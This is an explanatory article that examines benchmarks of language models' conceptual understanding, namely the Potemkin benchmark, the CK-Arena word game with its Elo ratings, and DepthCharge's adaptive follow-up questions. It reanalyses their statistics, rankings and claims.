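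The researchers extended the idea to other concepts with an automated procedure. They gave a model questions from MMLU, and whenever it answered one correctly, they had it write and answer five new questions about the same concept. They then had it insert a subtle error into each answer and grade both the original and altered versions. Each grade that differed from the expected one counted as a potemkin. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, which is double the share of unexpected grades (about 31%).

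Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and either is a failure. In one example, the model correctly answered that two people would be third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then graded that answer as incorrect. The procedure misses the failure when a model accepts its own wrong answer, so the true rate could be higher.

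The bound holds only if every unexpected grade reflects a misunderstanding of the concept. The grading prompt told the model to accept an answer only if it was "completely correct", including the reasoning, so a strict grader might reject a good answer over a minor slip in its explanation. A model may also miss an error that was meant to be subtle because it didn't read carefully enough.

The two procedures also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the second-highest incoherence score (0.62) but the lowest rate in the automated procedure (0.36), while Gemini 2.0 has a low incoherence score (0.10) and the highest automated rate (0.86). Across the nine models, Spearman's ρ between the two measures is about −0.36. With so few models, this correlation is too weak to show that the rankings are reversed, but it gives no evidence that the two procedures measure the same thing.

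### Objections

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the use of a definition as the keystone, since students memorise definitions and typical problems to pass exams without deep understanding. If so, defining a concept doesn't show that even a person understands it, and a model that can define a haiku but not write one might resemble a student who has only memorised the definition.

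Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications to pass the keystone. They then measured how often a model that passed also answered all ten further questions about the concept correctly. The share rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications added. The researchers describe the gain as modest, although the share more than doubled. Answering all ten correctly is also a strict standard, since a model with a 0.91 probability of answering each question correctly would meet it only about 39% of the time. Still, the simulation shows that models would often pass a larger keystone of this kind and then get at least one further question wrong.

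A more serious gap, which the LessWrong post also notes, is that the paper has no human comparison group. In the formal argument, a person who passes the keystone has the correct interpretation and so makes no mistakes. But someone who understands haikus and knows the 5-7-5 rule can still miscount a line. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that the tasks are too hard by giving examples of failures that people who understand the concept would not make. They selected those examples to illustrate the point, so the examples can't show how often people fail. The claim that models misunderstand in ways that people don't is central to the paper, and testing it would require giving people the same definition, classification and editing tasks.

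The post also objects that doubling the error rates inflates them. This is a fair complaint about presentation, but doubling is an ordinary correction for guessing and doesn't change the order of the models. The post's own table understates the error rates for generation and editing, reporting about 20% where the study found 40%, because it halves these rates too, although the researchers had never doubled them.

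Some labels are open to dispute too, such as whether a Reddit post shows catastrophising, which the benchmark decides by the majority view of three psychologists. The models' average rate for classifying biases was 0.69, compared with 0.55 for literary techniques and 0.42 for game theory, where economics PhD students wrote the examples. Part of the high rate for biases may therefore come from the labels. But the models misclassified about 21% of the game theory examples, so disputed labels can't explain the whole gap.

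*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) illustrates how much experts can disagree about concepts. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 propose counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as friend, neighbour and game. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level. The raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, while Opus 4.5, acting as a judge, accepted 60%. One counterexample described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Opus 4.5 counted this as a game, but four of the five raters did not.

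Concepts like these probably have no single correct interpretation f\* to measure a model against. Haikus and zero-sum games have much sharper boundaries than friendship, so the problem affects only some of the 32 concepts. Analogy and catastrophising are probably closer to everyday concepts like friendship.

### Has the gap closed in newer models?

The main experiment tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025. The later studies closest to it each repeat part of the idea with different tasks, so none gives an updated potemkin rate for the original benchmark.

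In the most direct follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts from MMLU and four other benchmarks. As in the earlier incoherence test, each model first tried to produce something with a given property and then judged whether it had succeeded. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.89 when asked for a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when asked for an invalid one.

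These results can be roughly compared with the older ones, because an incoherence score of 0.22 equals a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, which is also the midpoint of 0.89 and 0.67. The match is partly a coincidence, since the concepts and prompts are different and the new group still includes GPT-4o. Still, it is hard to see a general improvement. GPT-4o had the worst incoherence score in the earlier study but came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests, while the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially worse on closely related ones. A model's rank on such tests evidently depends a great deal on the choice of concepts and prompts.

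A model can also be consistent but wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they controlled for accuracy on a medical benchmark, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes (p = 0.036). Within any one model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept, so the finding rests on differences among only ten models. The link may arise because some models tend to approve whatever they are shown, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully separate this tendency from consistent use of a concept.

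Newer models also have trouble with definitions, the part of the original benchmark that seemed nearly solved. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. Some false versions omitted a phrase, such as "of a neural network" in the definition of a hyperparameter, and others replaced a key term with a related but wrong word. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had to label each definition as correct or incorrect.

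All five models were better at spotting false definitions than at accepting true ones. Most rejected many correct definitions and sometimes invented reasons to do so. Opus 4.6 instead tended to be too lenient, often noticing a problem and accepting the definition anyway. The imaginary system that rejects every poem would show the same imbalance in an extreme form. Some rejections may be defensible, though, since a standard's short official definition can be imprecise. The experiment also tests whether models recognise definitions, and a model that finds fault with the standard's wording might still write a good definition of the term.

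Another experiment, in *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), compares how often models describe a correct strategy with how often they carry one out. It uses a Hotelling market, a standard game theory problem in which competing sellers choose where to locate. Across five conditions with 27 judgments each, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out only once. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it described and carried out correct strategies equally often, in 25.9% of cases each. The paper concludes that the gap between description and execution had fully closed in that condition.

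That conclusion is too strong, because equal totals can come from different cases. The gap for this condition in the same table is 14.8%, which makes sense if it is the share of cases where the model described a correct strategy but failed to follow it. On that reading, GPT-5-mini failed to act on four of its seven correct descriptions. The result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because the numbers are tiny and both models are small versions of their generation.

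The Korean study *KLEAR* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort the wrong answers of three Korean models by cause, separating false recall from errors in applying a rule, where a model stated the rule correctly but misjudged its scope or conditions. Two of the models were then given the relevant knowledge. K-EXAONE corrected 91.0% of its recall errors and 75.9% of its errors in applying a rule, while Solar Open corrected 84.7% and 78.9%. Some of those corrections might have happened on any second attempt. But if most of them are due to the added knowledge, many failures to use a correctly stated rule reflect missing facts about when it applies. The Potemkin benchmark would count such failures as misunderstandings of the concept. A version that supplied the missing facts could help distinguish them from real misunderstandings.

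Models have improved rapidly on visual puzzles from one generation to the next. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests 16 concepts, such as "above and below" and "center", with puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to new cases. Qwen3-32B reached 10.50% accuracy. The newer Qwen3.5-27B, which has fewer parameters, averaged 66.04% on one group of concepts and 60.92% on the other. Models still often failed to apply a rule consistently across a puzzle's test cases, and they did worse at comparing objects than at judging their positions.

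These puzzles don't ask for a definition first, so they measure how well models use concepts but not the gap between defining and using them. The two studies with the newest large models, one by Mancoridis and Hitzig and the other by Ejaz and colleagues, stop at GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. At least one model from early 2026 therefore still had the gap, but its size in the leading models at the end of that year is unknown.

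## A word game that tests how models tell concepts apart

CK-Arena tests similar knowledge to the Potemkin benchmark, but in a word game among several models. Xu and colleagues published the CK-Arena paper in May 2025 and revised it in February 2026.

The game predates CK-Arena. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) traces it to the television show Happy Camp in 2012 and uses it as a test of general intelligence. *GameEval* (2023) compares models in pairs, with one as the spy and the other as the villagers, then swaps their roles. CK-Arena builds on the version in *MAgIC* (2023), which treats the game as a test of cognition, adaptability, rationality and collaboration. Xu and colleagues use it to measure how well models tell concepts apart. They collected 529 pairs of related English words, 220 of them concrete nouns, and kept the rules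 the same for every pair, so each new pair gives a new test.

### One game from start to finish

In an example from Xu and colleagues, four civilian models receive the word "football" and two undercover models receive "basketball". As in the game with monkeys and apes, the models aren't told who is in the majority.

In each round, the players take turns describing their word in a short sentence, which may not repeat an earlier description. A model must first write down who it thinks has which word and how it plans to play, but the other players see only its description. The instructions advise starting with a vague description and getting more specific once the roles are clearer.

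"This sport is played by two teams" is a safe opening because it fits both "basketball" and "football". If the next player says that athletes mostly touch the ball with their lower body, a model with "basketball" can tell that this player has a different word, but not which of them is in the minority. If two more descriptions fit football better, the model should conclude that it is undercover and mention only features that the sports share. Mentioning a hoop would reveal that it is undercover. Civilians, by contrast, look suspicious if they stay vague for too long.

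After the descriptions, everyone votes, and the player with the most votes leaves. The civilians win when both undercover players are gone. The undercover players win when there are as many of them left as civilians. If the first two votes both remove civilians, two players remain on each side and the game ends. A game lasts at most four votes if every vote removes someone.

If players voted at random, these rules would favour the undercover players. The first vote would remove an undercover player one time in three. The civilians would then win with probability 3/5, compared with 1/5 if the first vote removed a civilian. Their overall chance would be 1/3 × 3/5 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 1/3. In the games played, they won about two thirds of the time, so the voters did learn something from the descriptions.

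### Judges and filters

A model could avoid suspicion by copying other players or by describing its word falsely. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues had two other models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score every sentence from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. These judges knew both words.

Novelty is how much a sentence adds to what others have said. In the judges' instructions, "a ball kicked on grass" earns 0.4 if someone has already mentioned a ball used on a green field. Reasonableness is how well the sentence fits the player's own word. "It gives me a headache" earns only 0.2 for a soccer ball, because the link to heading the ball is far-fetched. The system filters out sentences that fail on either measure. The judges also score relevance, or how specifically a sentence points to the word, but a low score is not a fault because players may be vague on purpose.

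A human panel then reviewed the statements, and the team changed 3.1% of the scores. This low figure is weak evidence of how much independent raters would have agreed, because the reviewers could see the judges' scores.

The filters leave little variation in reasonableness. The six models in the main comparison averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 in either role, so they rarely gave a description that didn't fit their own word. Using maps that place similar sentences close together, the paper also reports that some models seldom repeated themselves, and it treats this variety as a sign of deep knowledge. But variety is hard to interpret, because a model can express one shallow idea in many ways, and a model that knows many features of a word may leave most of them out to avoid exposure. Xu and colleagues attribute the low novelty scores of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B to caution. DeepSeek-V3 won about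 as often with much higher novelty, so neither style was clearly better.

### From results to ratings

A win rate depends on the opposition, and a model that meets only weak opponents will look strong. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for this. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports such ratings for language models that play chess. Before a game, the ratings of the two sides give each player an expected score:

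E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_o − R) / 400))

R is the player's rating and R_o is the rating of the opposition. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. After the game, the player's rating changes by

K(S − E)

where S is the actual score and K determines how much a single game counts. In chess, S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Beating a much weaker opponent adds few points because E was already close to 1.

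Xu and colleagues replace the simple win or loss with a combined score:

S = 0.75 × win + 0.15 × survival + 0.10 × voting accuracy

Survival is how long the player stays in the game, on a scale from 0 to 1. A civilian that survives for two thirds of the game, votes correctly half the time and is on the winning side scores 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.67 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.90. A player on the losing side scores at most 0.25, even if it survives to the end and never votes wrongly, while a player on the winning side scores at least 0.75. The judges' ratings don't enter the formula, so a good description affects the rating only by changing how the game goes.

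All models start with a rating of 0. K begins at 60 and falls after every 12 games towards a minimum of 5, reaching about 12 after 60 games. Early games therefore move a model's rating quickly to roughly the right value, and later games make smaller adjustments.

The formula also has to allow for the civilians' advantage. They win about two thirds of the games, so without a correction a model would gain points just for receiving the majority word more often. Xu and colleagues therefore add a temporary bonus to the civilians' rating when they calculate E. The bonus D should give equally rated sides an expected score of 2/3 for the civilians:

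1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) = 2/3, so 10^(D/400) = 2 and D = 400 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120

With this bonus, the civilian in the example above gains 60 × (0.90 − 0.67), or about 14 points, if it is the model's first game and all ratings are 0. An undercover player with the same score would gain about 34, because its expected score was 0.33.

The bonus suits a plain win rate better than S. In the six-model comparison, civilians won 67% of the time and survived 66% of the time, which gives an average S of about 0.60 plus a tenth of their voting accuracy. Their average S would match the expected 0.67 only if they voted correctly about 64% of the time. Any mismatch is small and matters mostly for a model that has played one role unusually often.

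### Six models in the same games

The main comparison covers six models from 2024 and early 2025. Xu and colleagues give win rates as decimals. The counts in brackets below are reconstructions, the whole numbers that fit both the reported win rates and survival rates.

| Model | Win rate as civilian | Win rate as undercover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.685 (61 of 89) | 0.348 (23 of 66) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.685 (76 of 111) | 0.364 (16 of 44) |
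| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.681 (77 of 113) | 0.357 (15 of 42) |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.670 (63 of 94) | 0.328 (20 of 61) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.664 (73 of 110) | 0.311 (14 of 45) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.641 (66 of 103) | 0.269 (14 of 52) |

The reconstruction is probably right because the counts are consistent. Each model has 155 games, and the civilian column adds up to 620 and the undercover column to 310, exactly what 155 games with four civilians and two undercover players would produce. It follows that all six models played in every game and that the civilians won 104 of them.

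The undercover column in the table follows from the civilian column, so it adds no independent evidence about which model is better, even though the bottom three models are in the same order in both. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a civilian in 103 games, and the civilians won 66 of these. The civilians won 104 games altogether, so they must have won 38 of the 52 in which Claude was undercover. That leaves 14 undercover wins for Claude, as the table shows. The same subtraction works for every model.

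The civilian win rates range only from 0.641 to 0.685. Between Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku the gap is 0.044. If their games were separate samples, its standard error would be

√(0.685 × 0.315 / 111 + 0.641 × 0.359 / 103) ≈ 0.065

However, the samples overlap. Whenever both models were civilians, they won or lost together, so luck in those games affected both equally. If the organisers assigned roles at random, this happened in about 69 games, which reduces the standard error to around 0.04. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is then about one standard error.

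All six models can also be compared at once. Claude won about six fewer games than an average player would have with the same mix of roles, and the other five models were each within about three games of average. Over 155 games, chance alone typically produces a deviation of about six. Six equally good models would usually differ by more than these six do, so the table doesn't support ranking any of them above another.

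The models may still differ in skill. A civilian shares its result with three other models, so a strong player can lose because its partners vote badly. Mixed teams therefore hide some of the difference. *GameEval* avoids this problem by making every villager the same model, but this pairing needs many more games to compare many models.

Survival measures individual performance better than winning does, because the other players vote out one model at a time. Qwen2.5-72B survived in 72.1% of its games as a civilian and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 62.1%. This gap is about 1.5 standard errors by the simple formula and is the widest of 15 possible comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance too.

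Claude came last when Xu and colleagues used nouns and first when they used verbs. This might suggest that models understand some kinds of concept better than others, but it could also be chance. The verb results are again reconstructions, and they fit only 30 games. Claude won 13 of 19 as a civilian and 8 of 11 as an undercover player, for a total of 21, while an average player in those roles would have won about 15. The difference is about two standard deviations, but if all six models were equally good, the best would still be this far ahead roughly one time in ten. The reversal is worth testing again with several hundred games. Xu and colleagues say that the game works mainly for nouns, which have more features to describe.

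### The leaderboard of 18 models

The revised paper also ranks 18 models by Elo rating. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B are the anchors, or fixed points of comparison, and each new model plays at least 60 rounds against them. The newest models on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. Xu and colleagues place GPT-5 in the top group, above all the DeepSeek and Qwen models, and find only modest differences between older and newer versions of those two families. A model that consistently beats opponents rated 0 should settle at about 420, which means an expected score of 0.92 against them.

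Xu and colleagues ran the evaluation in forward and reverse order. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.99 and differed by at most 1.72 points. This check is useful because Elo ratings can depend on the order in which games are counted, especially when K falls over time. But it doesn't test whether a new set of games would produce the same ranking. Even at the minimum K of 5, winning a game instead of losing it would move a rating by about 4 points, more than twice the largest difference between the two orders.

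The formulas allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. If 60 rounds means 60 full games and a typical win scores about 0.8 more than a typical loss, the average score has a standard error of about 0.05. Between sides of similar strength, one Elo point changes the expected score by about 0.0013, so the rating has a standard error close to 40 points. For the difference between two models tested this way, it is about 55 points. The "modest" differences within the DeepSeek and Qwen families may well be smaller than that, in which case the leaderboard couldn't show whether the newer versions had improved at all.

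Leaderboards for similar games have errors of the same size. Clocktower Radio, a hobby project that ranks models at a social deduction game, shows a 95% margin next to each rating. It calculates the ratings from all matches at once, so the order of play doesn't affect them. GPT-5.2 at its medium setting has a margin of ±61 points after 82 matches. Kimi K2.6 is first with 1,747 points, but its margin is ±105 after 34 matches, so its range overlaps with that of the tenth-place model, which has 1,614.

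On LMArena, people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. In a 2025 snapshot of LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, the top five text ratings were each based on between about 6,300 and 54,000 votes, yet four models with ratings from 1,441 to 1,451 shared first place. Ratings based on 60 games per model are less precise, so a leaderboard that uses them needs far wider gaps to separate models. Its rankings should also include margins of error or shared places.

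### Concepts or bluffing?

Even a perfectly precise ranking wouldn't show whether models win because they know the concepts or because they bluff well. Other researchers use such games to test social skills. Google uses Werewolf, in which some players conceal their role, to test how well models deceive others and notice manipulation. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) uses a one-spy version of the word game to test how well models infer other players' intentions. Although the study isn't about concepts, one of its word pairs, the spider families Filistatidae and Hypochilidae, requires more specialised knowledge than most pairs of everyday nouns.

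Xu and colleagues respond to the objection in three ways. They give all players the same strategic advice, which should reduce the differences that come from strategy. They point out that results in the game agree with results on 5,733 questions made from its transcripts. They also ran two experiments in which models had to follow a fixed strategy.

In the first, Qwen2.5-72B played against the usual opponents under three restrictions. As the conservative player it always gave vague descriptions, as the aggressive player it always gave specific ones, and as the random player it switched between the two.

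| Strategy | Win rate as civilian | Win rate as undercover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.685 | 0.364 | 0.594 |
| Conservative | 0.517 | 0.357 | 0.465 |
| Aggressive | 0.664 | 0.196 | 0.506 |
| Random | 0.612 | 0.265 | 0.527 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that simple tricks are not enough to win. The overall figures support this more strongly for some strategies than for others. If each restricted version played about 155 games, only the conservative player's drop would exceed two standard errors.

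The separate columns show that being vague barely lowered Qwen2.5-72B's win rate as an undercover player, and being specific lowered it only slightly as a civilian. A player that was specific as a civilian (0.664) and vague when undercover (0.357) could combine these win rates. With the usual four civilians and two undercover players, it would win about 56% of its games, compared with 58% for the unrestricted player. So a simple rule, plus knowing which side one is on, could provide most of the benefit of playing freely.

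A player has to work out which side it is on from the other players' descriptions, which requires some knowledge of concepts. A model has to know how people play both sports to see that "mostly touched with the lower body" doesn't fit basketball. But this knowledge is easy for everyday nouns, and the hard part may be keeping track of several players, deciding when the evidence is strong enough, and acting on it. The experiment can't separate these abilities, because the fixed strategies remove the choice of how specific to be but don't change the knowledge a player needs.

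In the second experiment, the six players in each game were four copies of GPT-5, one of DeepSeek-V3 and one of Qwen2.5-72B. One copy of GPT-5 played freely, and the other three followed the fixed strategies. The copy that played freely finished with a rating of +170, the random one with +132, the aggressive one with +57 and the conservative one with −16. DeepSeek-V3 finished with +10 and Qwen2.5-72B with −5.

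Here, too, the free player did best, as Xu and colleagues expected. More surprisingly, the copy of GPT-5 that chose at random between vague and specific descriptions scored +132, more than 120 points above both other models, which played without restrictions. GPT-5's advantage evidently doesn't depend much on choosing the right level of detail. It may have found better features to mention, which would support the conceptual reading, or it may have voted better, since the restrictions applied only to descriptions. Separate results for voting accuracy would help distinguish these explanations.

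Xu and colleagues write that success requires adaptive reasoning based on conceptual understanding, including the ability to adjust descriptions to the role and the context. A single fixed trick would therefore not be enough to win. But adjusting to one's role is also a strategy that good bluffers use. A more direct test would change what the players know while keeping the strategic problem the same. The organisers could give every player a list of true features for its own word and for several related words. If the ranking stayed the same, differences in knowledge of these features would be unlikely to explain it.

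The human results also make it harder to believe that the game tests only conceptual understanding. People did poorly, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the game requiring broad, consistent knowledge of many domains that few individuals have. That explanation is odd for a test built from common nouns, which the team chose because they are close to daily life. Most adults know how a monkey differs from an ape, or at least how a football differs from a basketball. If they still lose, winning must depend on something else, such as constant attention to every sentence or familiarity with how language models describe things. If the explanation is correct, the game depends a good deal on breadth of knowledge, although it was meant to test more than that.

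### The comparison with general ability

The abstracts of both versions claim that results in the game differ from general ability. The first version, which appeared at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference as *Probe by Gaming*, describes conceptual knowledge as "not strictly aligned with parameter size or general model capabilities". Xu and colleagues' revised abstract omits size but keeps a similar phrase about overall capability. Their conclusion adds that skill in coding or mathematics doesn't necessarily carry over to concepts.

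Neither version reports a rank correlation between the game and MMLU or any other general benchmark. Without one, "not strictly aligned" is a very weak claim, because any correlation below 1, even 0.95, would satisfy it. Sampling error alone would push the correlation below 1 even if the game and MMLU measured the same ability. The broad pattern of the leaderboard is also what we would expect if the game agreed closely with general benchmarks, since GPT-5 is well ahead of older models such as Qwen2.5-72B.

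The evidence for the original claim about size was also narrow. Xu and colleagues compared different sizes of Qwen2.5 only on pairs of food words. They chose this category because it had the most pairs and because the 72-billion-parameter version had already done well on it.

The best evidence for a mismatch in rankings is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better in the game than other models. Training models to reason this way has greatly raised scores in mathematics and coding, so a test that it doesn't affect would probably rank models differently. But the game's format may explain part of the result. Every model must write an analysis of the roles and a plan before describing its word, so the other models reason in writing too. Also, GPT-5, which is near the top of the leaderboard, is a reasoning model.

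The available Potemkin benchmark results can't fill the gap between MMLU and CK-Arena either. Only GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 appear in both the main Potemkin table and the six-model comparison. Their win rates as civilians are within 0.015 of each other, so the game doesn't rank them reliably enough to compare with their order on Potemkin's single questions.

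## Follow-up questions on a model's own answers

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Sheppert, who published DepthCharge in March 2026, compared the test's ranking of models with MMLU's and found a different order.

### How DepthCharge chooses its questions

The examiner in DepthCharge is a language model with a search tool. On a topic such as influenza, it starts with several subtopics, for example causes, symptoms and types. For each subtopic, it looks up a verifiable fact, turns it into a question and asks the model under test. It then checks the answer against the fact. A long-winded answer counts as correct if it contains the key information.

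After a correct answer, the examiner picks out concepts the model mentioned and looks for a more specialised fact about one of them. For example, if a model mentions neuraminidase inhibitors when asked about flu treatment, the next question will be about them. A wrong answer ends that line of questioning.

The difficulty rises every three levels. The examiner takes its facts from Wikipedia summaries at levels 1 to 3, full Wikipedia articles at levels 4 to 6, professional guidelines and standards at levels 7 to 9, and research literature after that.

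Every level has 30 questions, divided among the remaining lines. If ten lines remain, each gets three questions, and a single remaining line would get all 30. This prevents the accuracy at deep levels from depending on one or two answers. But ten questions about one enzyme are less informative than ten about different enzymes, because a model that knows one fact about an enzyme probably knows others. When few lines remain, the accuracy is therefore less certain than it would be with 30 unrelated questions.

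### What the score rewards

Write A(d) for the share of correct answers at level d. The cumulative survival S(d) is the product of the accuracies so far, and the expected valid depth (EVD) is the sum of the survival values:

S(d) = A(1) × A(2) × … × A(d)

EVD = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(D)

D is the last level. Questioning stops once survival falls below 0.20, or at level 15.

Sheppert illustrates this with five lines of questioning. Four survive the first level, two survive the second, and one survives the third. The accuracies at the three levels are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so survival is 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20, and EVD is 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.40. The lines lasted 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 levels before an error or the end of the test, also an average of 1.4 levels. EVD therefore estimates how many follow-up levels a line of questioning lasts.

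The order of the errors matters a good deal. Three models could all average 80% over three levels and get different scores:

| Accuracy at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Survival | EVD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 1.00, 0.80, 0.48 | 2.28 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | 1.95 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.60, 0.48, 0.48 | 1.56 |

Accuracy at the first level is a factor in every term of the sum, while accuracy at the last level affects only one term. Sheppert defends this weighting as a model of real use, where a person who gets a wrong answer early stops trusting the rest. It is reasonable for a doctor asking a series of questions, but less suitable for measuring how much specialised knowledge a model has, because a few elementary mistakes can hide a lot of it.

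EVD also depends on the test settings. One model's EVD in medicine was 2.51 with one level per tier, 7.55 with three and 12.18 with five. A score is therefore useful mainly for comparing models tested with the same settings.

### Five models in four subjects

Sheppert tested five commercial models, identified only as A to E. The last column is the unweighted mean of the scores in the four subjects.

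| Model | Medicine | Constitutional law | Ancient Rome | Quantum computing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.55 | 6.49 | 4.96 | 5.33 | 6.08 |
| B | 5.41 | 4.16 | 5.36 | 5.06 | 5.00 |
| C | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 6.06 | 5.31 |
| D | 4.85 | 6.94 | 5.24 | 6.21 | 5.81 |
| E | 3.52 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 3.45 | 3.67 |

EVD ranges from 3.45 to 7.55, while accuracy in the same 20 runs ranges only from 73% to 87%. Sheppert takes this as a sign that EVD reveals differences that don't show up in accuracy, but multiplication alone would widen the range about as much. A model with 87% accuracy at every level would stop at level 12 with an EVD of 5.4, and a model with 73% would stop at level 6 with an EVD of 2.3. The models also answered different mixtures of questions. Model E never got past level 7, so most of its questions were easy, whereas model A reached level 11 in two subjects. If both had answered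 the same questions at all levels, their accuracies would probably have been further apart.

Some of the published figures also contradict each other. In medicine, model A answered 100%, 76% and 77% of the questions correctly in the first three tiers. With 30 questions at every level, its EVD could be at most about 6.4 under the formula, even if the errors fell where they lowered the score least and the model made none at levels 10 and 11, but the published score is 7.55. For model D in constitutional law, the limit is about 5.8 and the published score is 6.94. Several other high scores also exceed their limits.

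If accuracy was the same at each level within a tier, the formula gives mean scores of about 4.8 for D, 4.5 for C and 4.4 for B. The order of these three doesn't change, but D's lead over B shrinks from 0.81 to 0.34.

### Second on MMLU, fourth on DepthCharge

Models A, B, C and D rank in that order on MMLU but in the order A, D, C, B on mean EVD, so Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0. Sheppert concludes from this comparison that breadth and depth are distinct, but it leaves out model E, which has the lowest EVD in every subject. If E is also last on MMLU, including it raises τ to 0.4.

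The main evidence for the conclusion is that D overtakes B, but it does so in only two of the four subjects, constitutional law and quantum computing. B is ahead in medicine and ancient Rome. Most of D's lead comes from constitutional law, where it is ahead by 2.78 points. Without that subject, D's average lead would be 0.16. Sheppert puts the standard error of one EVD at 0.3, so the standard error of a difference between two three-subject averages is about 0.24, which is larger than D's remaining lead.

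D's lead over B is more uncertain beyond these four subjects, where it is −0.56, 2.78, −0.12 and 1.15 points. The average is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.75 as an estimate for all the subjects Sheppert could have chosen, so a different set could easily have put B ahead.

The agreement between the EVD and MMLU rankings varies by subject. In medicine, both rank the models A, B, C, D, so τ is 1. In ancient Rome τ is 0, in constitutional law −0.33 and in quantum computing −0.67. If depth in general ranked models differently from breadth, the rankings should differ in medicine too. The pattern fits the simpler explanation that models have different strong subjects, and that these differences affect an average over four subjects more than an average over MMLU's 57.

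Sheppert's other comparisons suggest the same conclusion. D ranks second on both DepthCharge and HumanEval, a test of writing computer code. HumanEval's ranking agrees more with DepthCharge's (Kendall's τ = 0.67) than with MMLU's (τ = 0.33), although Sheppert describes the older benchmarks as consistent with each other. With only four models, none of these figures is reliable. A better test would compare the models' DepthCharge results in medicine and law with their scores on MMLU's medical and legal questions, so that the subjects stayed the same.

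### Why this is factual depth

Sheppert describes the test's purpose as comparing the "depth of understanding" of language models. Its example is a model that knows which viruses cause influenza but can't explain what neuraminidase does when new viruses leave a cell. Explaining that mechanism would require conceptual depth, but the test's questions only cover facts. A chain of questions about monkeys might lead from their diet to the name of a gene for colour vision without covering what makes a monkey different from an ape.

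The results also seem to measure how far a model's factual knowledge extends. Accuracy was 92 to 100% in the first tier, 52 to 84% in the second and 17 to 77% in the third. In the third tier, model D correctly answered 62% of the quantum computing questions but only 20% of the medicine questions. A general grasp of how concepts relate should carry over between subjects better than that, but knowledge of specialist facts need not.

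Sheppert lists three common kinds of error: models sometimes merged two related but distinct concepts, left out details, or gave outdated information. The first concerns concepts and is close to what the game with monkeys and apes tests. EVD counts all three alike, so a model that confuses two enzymes gets the same score as a model that leaves out the name of one.

The questions also become more specialised as the exchange gets longer, and models can lose accuracy just because a task is spread over several turns. Sheppert could separate these two effects by asking the same models the same questions in random order, each in a new conversation.

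### Different questions for each model

Each model's questions depend on its own answers, so no two models take the same test. One model may face questions about how influenza spreads and another about the structure of the virus. Sheppert tries to keep the difficulty equal by drawing the facts at each level from the same kind of source, but a Wikipedia article contains both easy and obscure details. The paper doesn't test whether the questions were equally hard. A simple check would be to give model B the questions written for model D, and vice versa.

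A model can also influence which follow-up questions it gets. If it gives short answers that mention only topics it handles well, the questions will be about those topics. Sheppert welcomes this because a model that avoids claims it can't support is more useful to professionals. That may be true, but the score then measures caution as well as knowledge, so two models with the same knowledge could get different scores.

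In educational testing, a computerised adaptive test can compare people who answer different questions. It chooses each question from a pool whose difficulties are already known from earlier test takers, and the score takes the difficulty into account. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) applies this to language models. Its adaptive method ranked new models with an average Kendall's τ of 0.75, against 0.71 for a fixed set of about as many highly discriminating questions. DepthCharge writes its questions during the test, so their difficulty isn't known in advance. Item response theory could estimate it only if several models answered the same questions.

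The grader adds further uncertainty. Sheppert had three language models from different families grade the same 100 answers. Two of them agreed on 90% (Cohen's kappa 0.77), and the third agreed with each of the others on 82% (kappa slightly under 0.6). Each model accepted between 66% and 70% of the answers, so none was much stricter overall.

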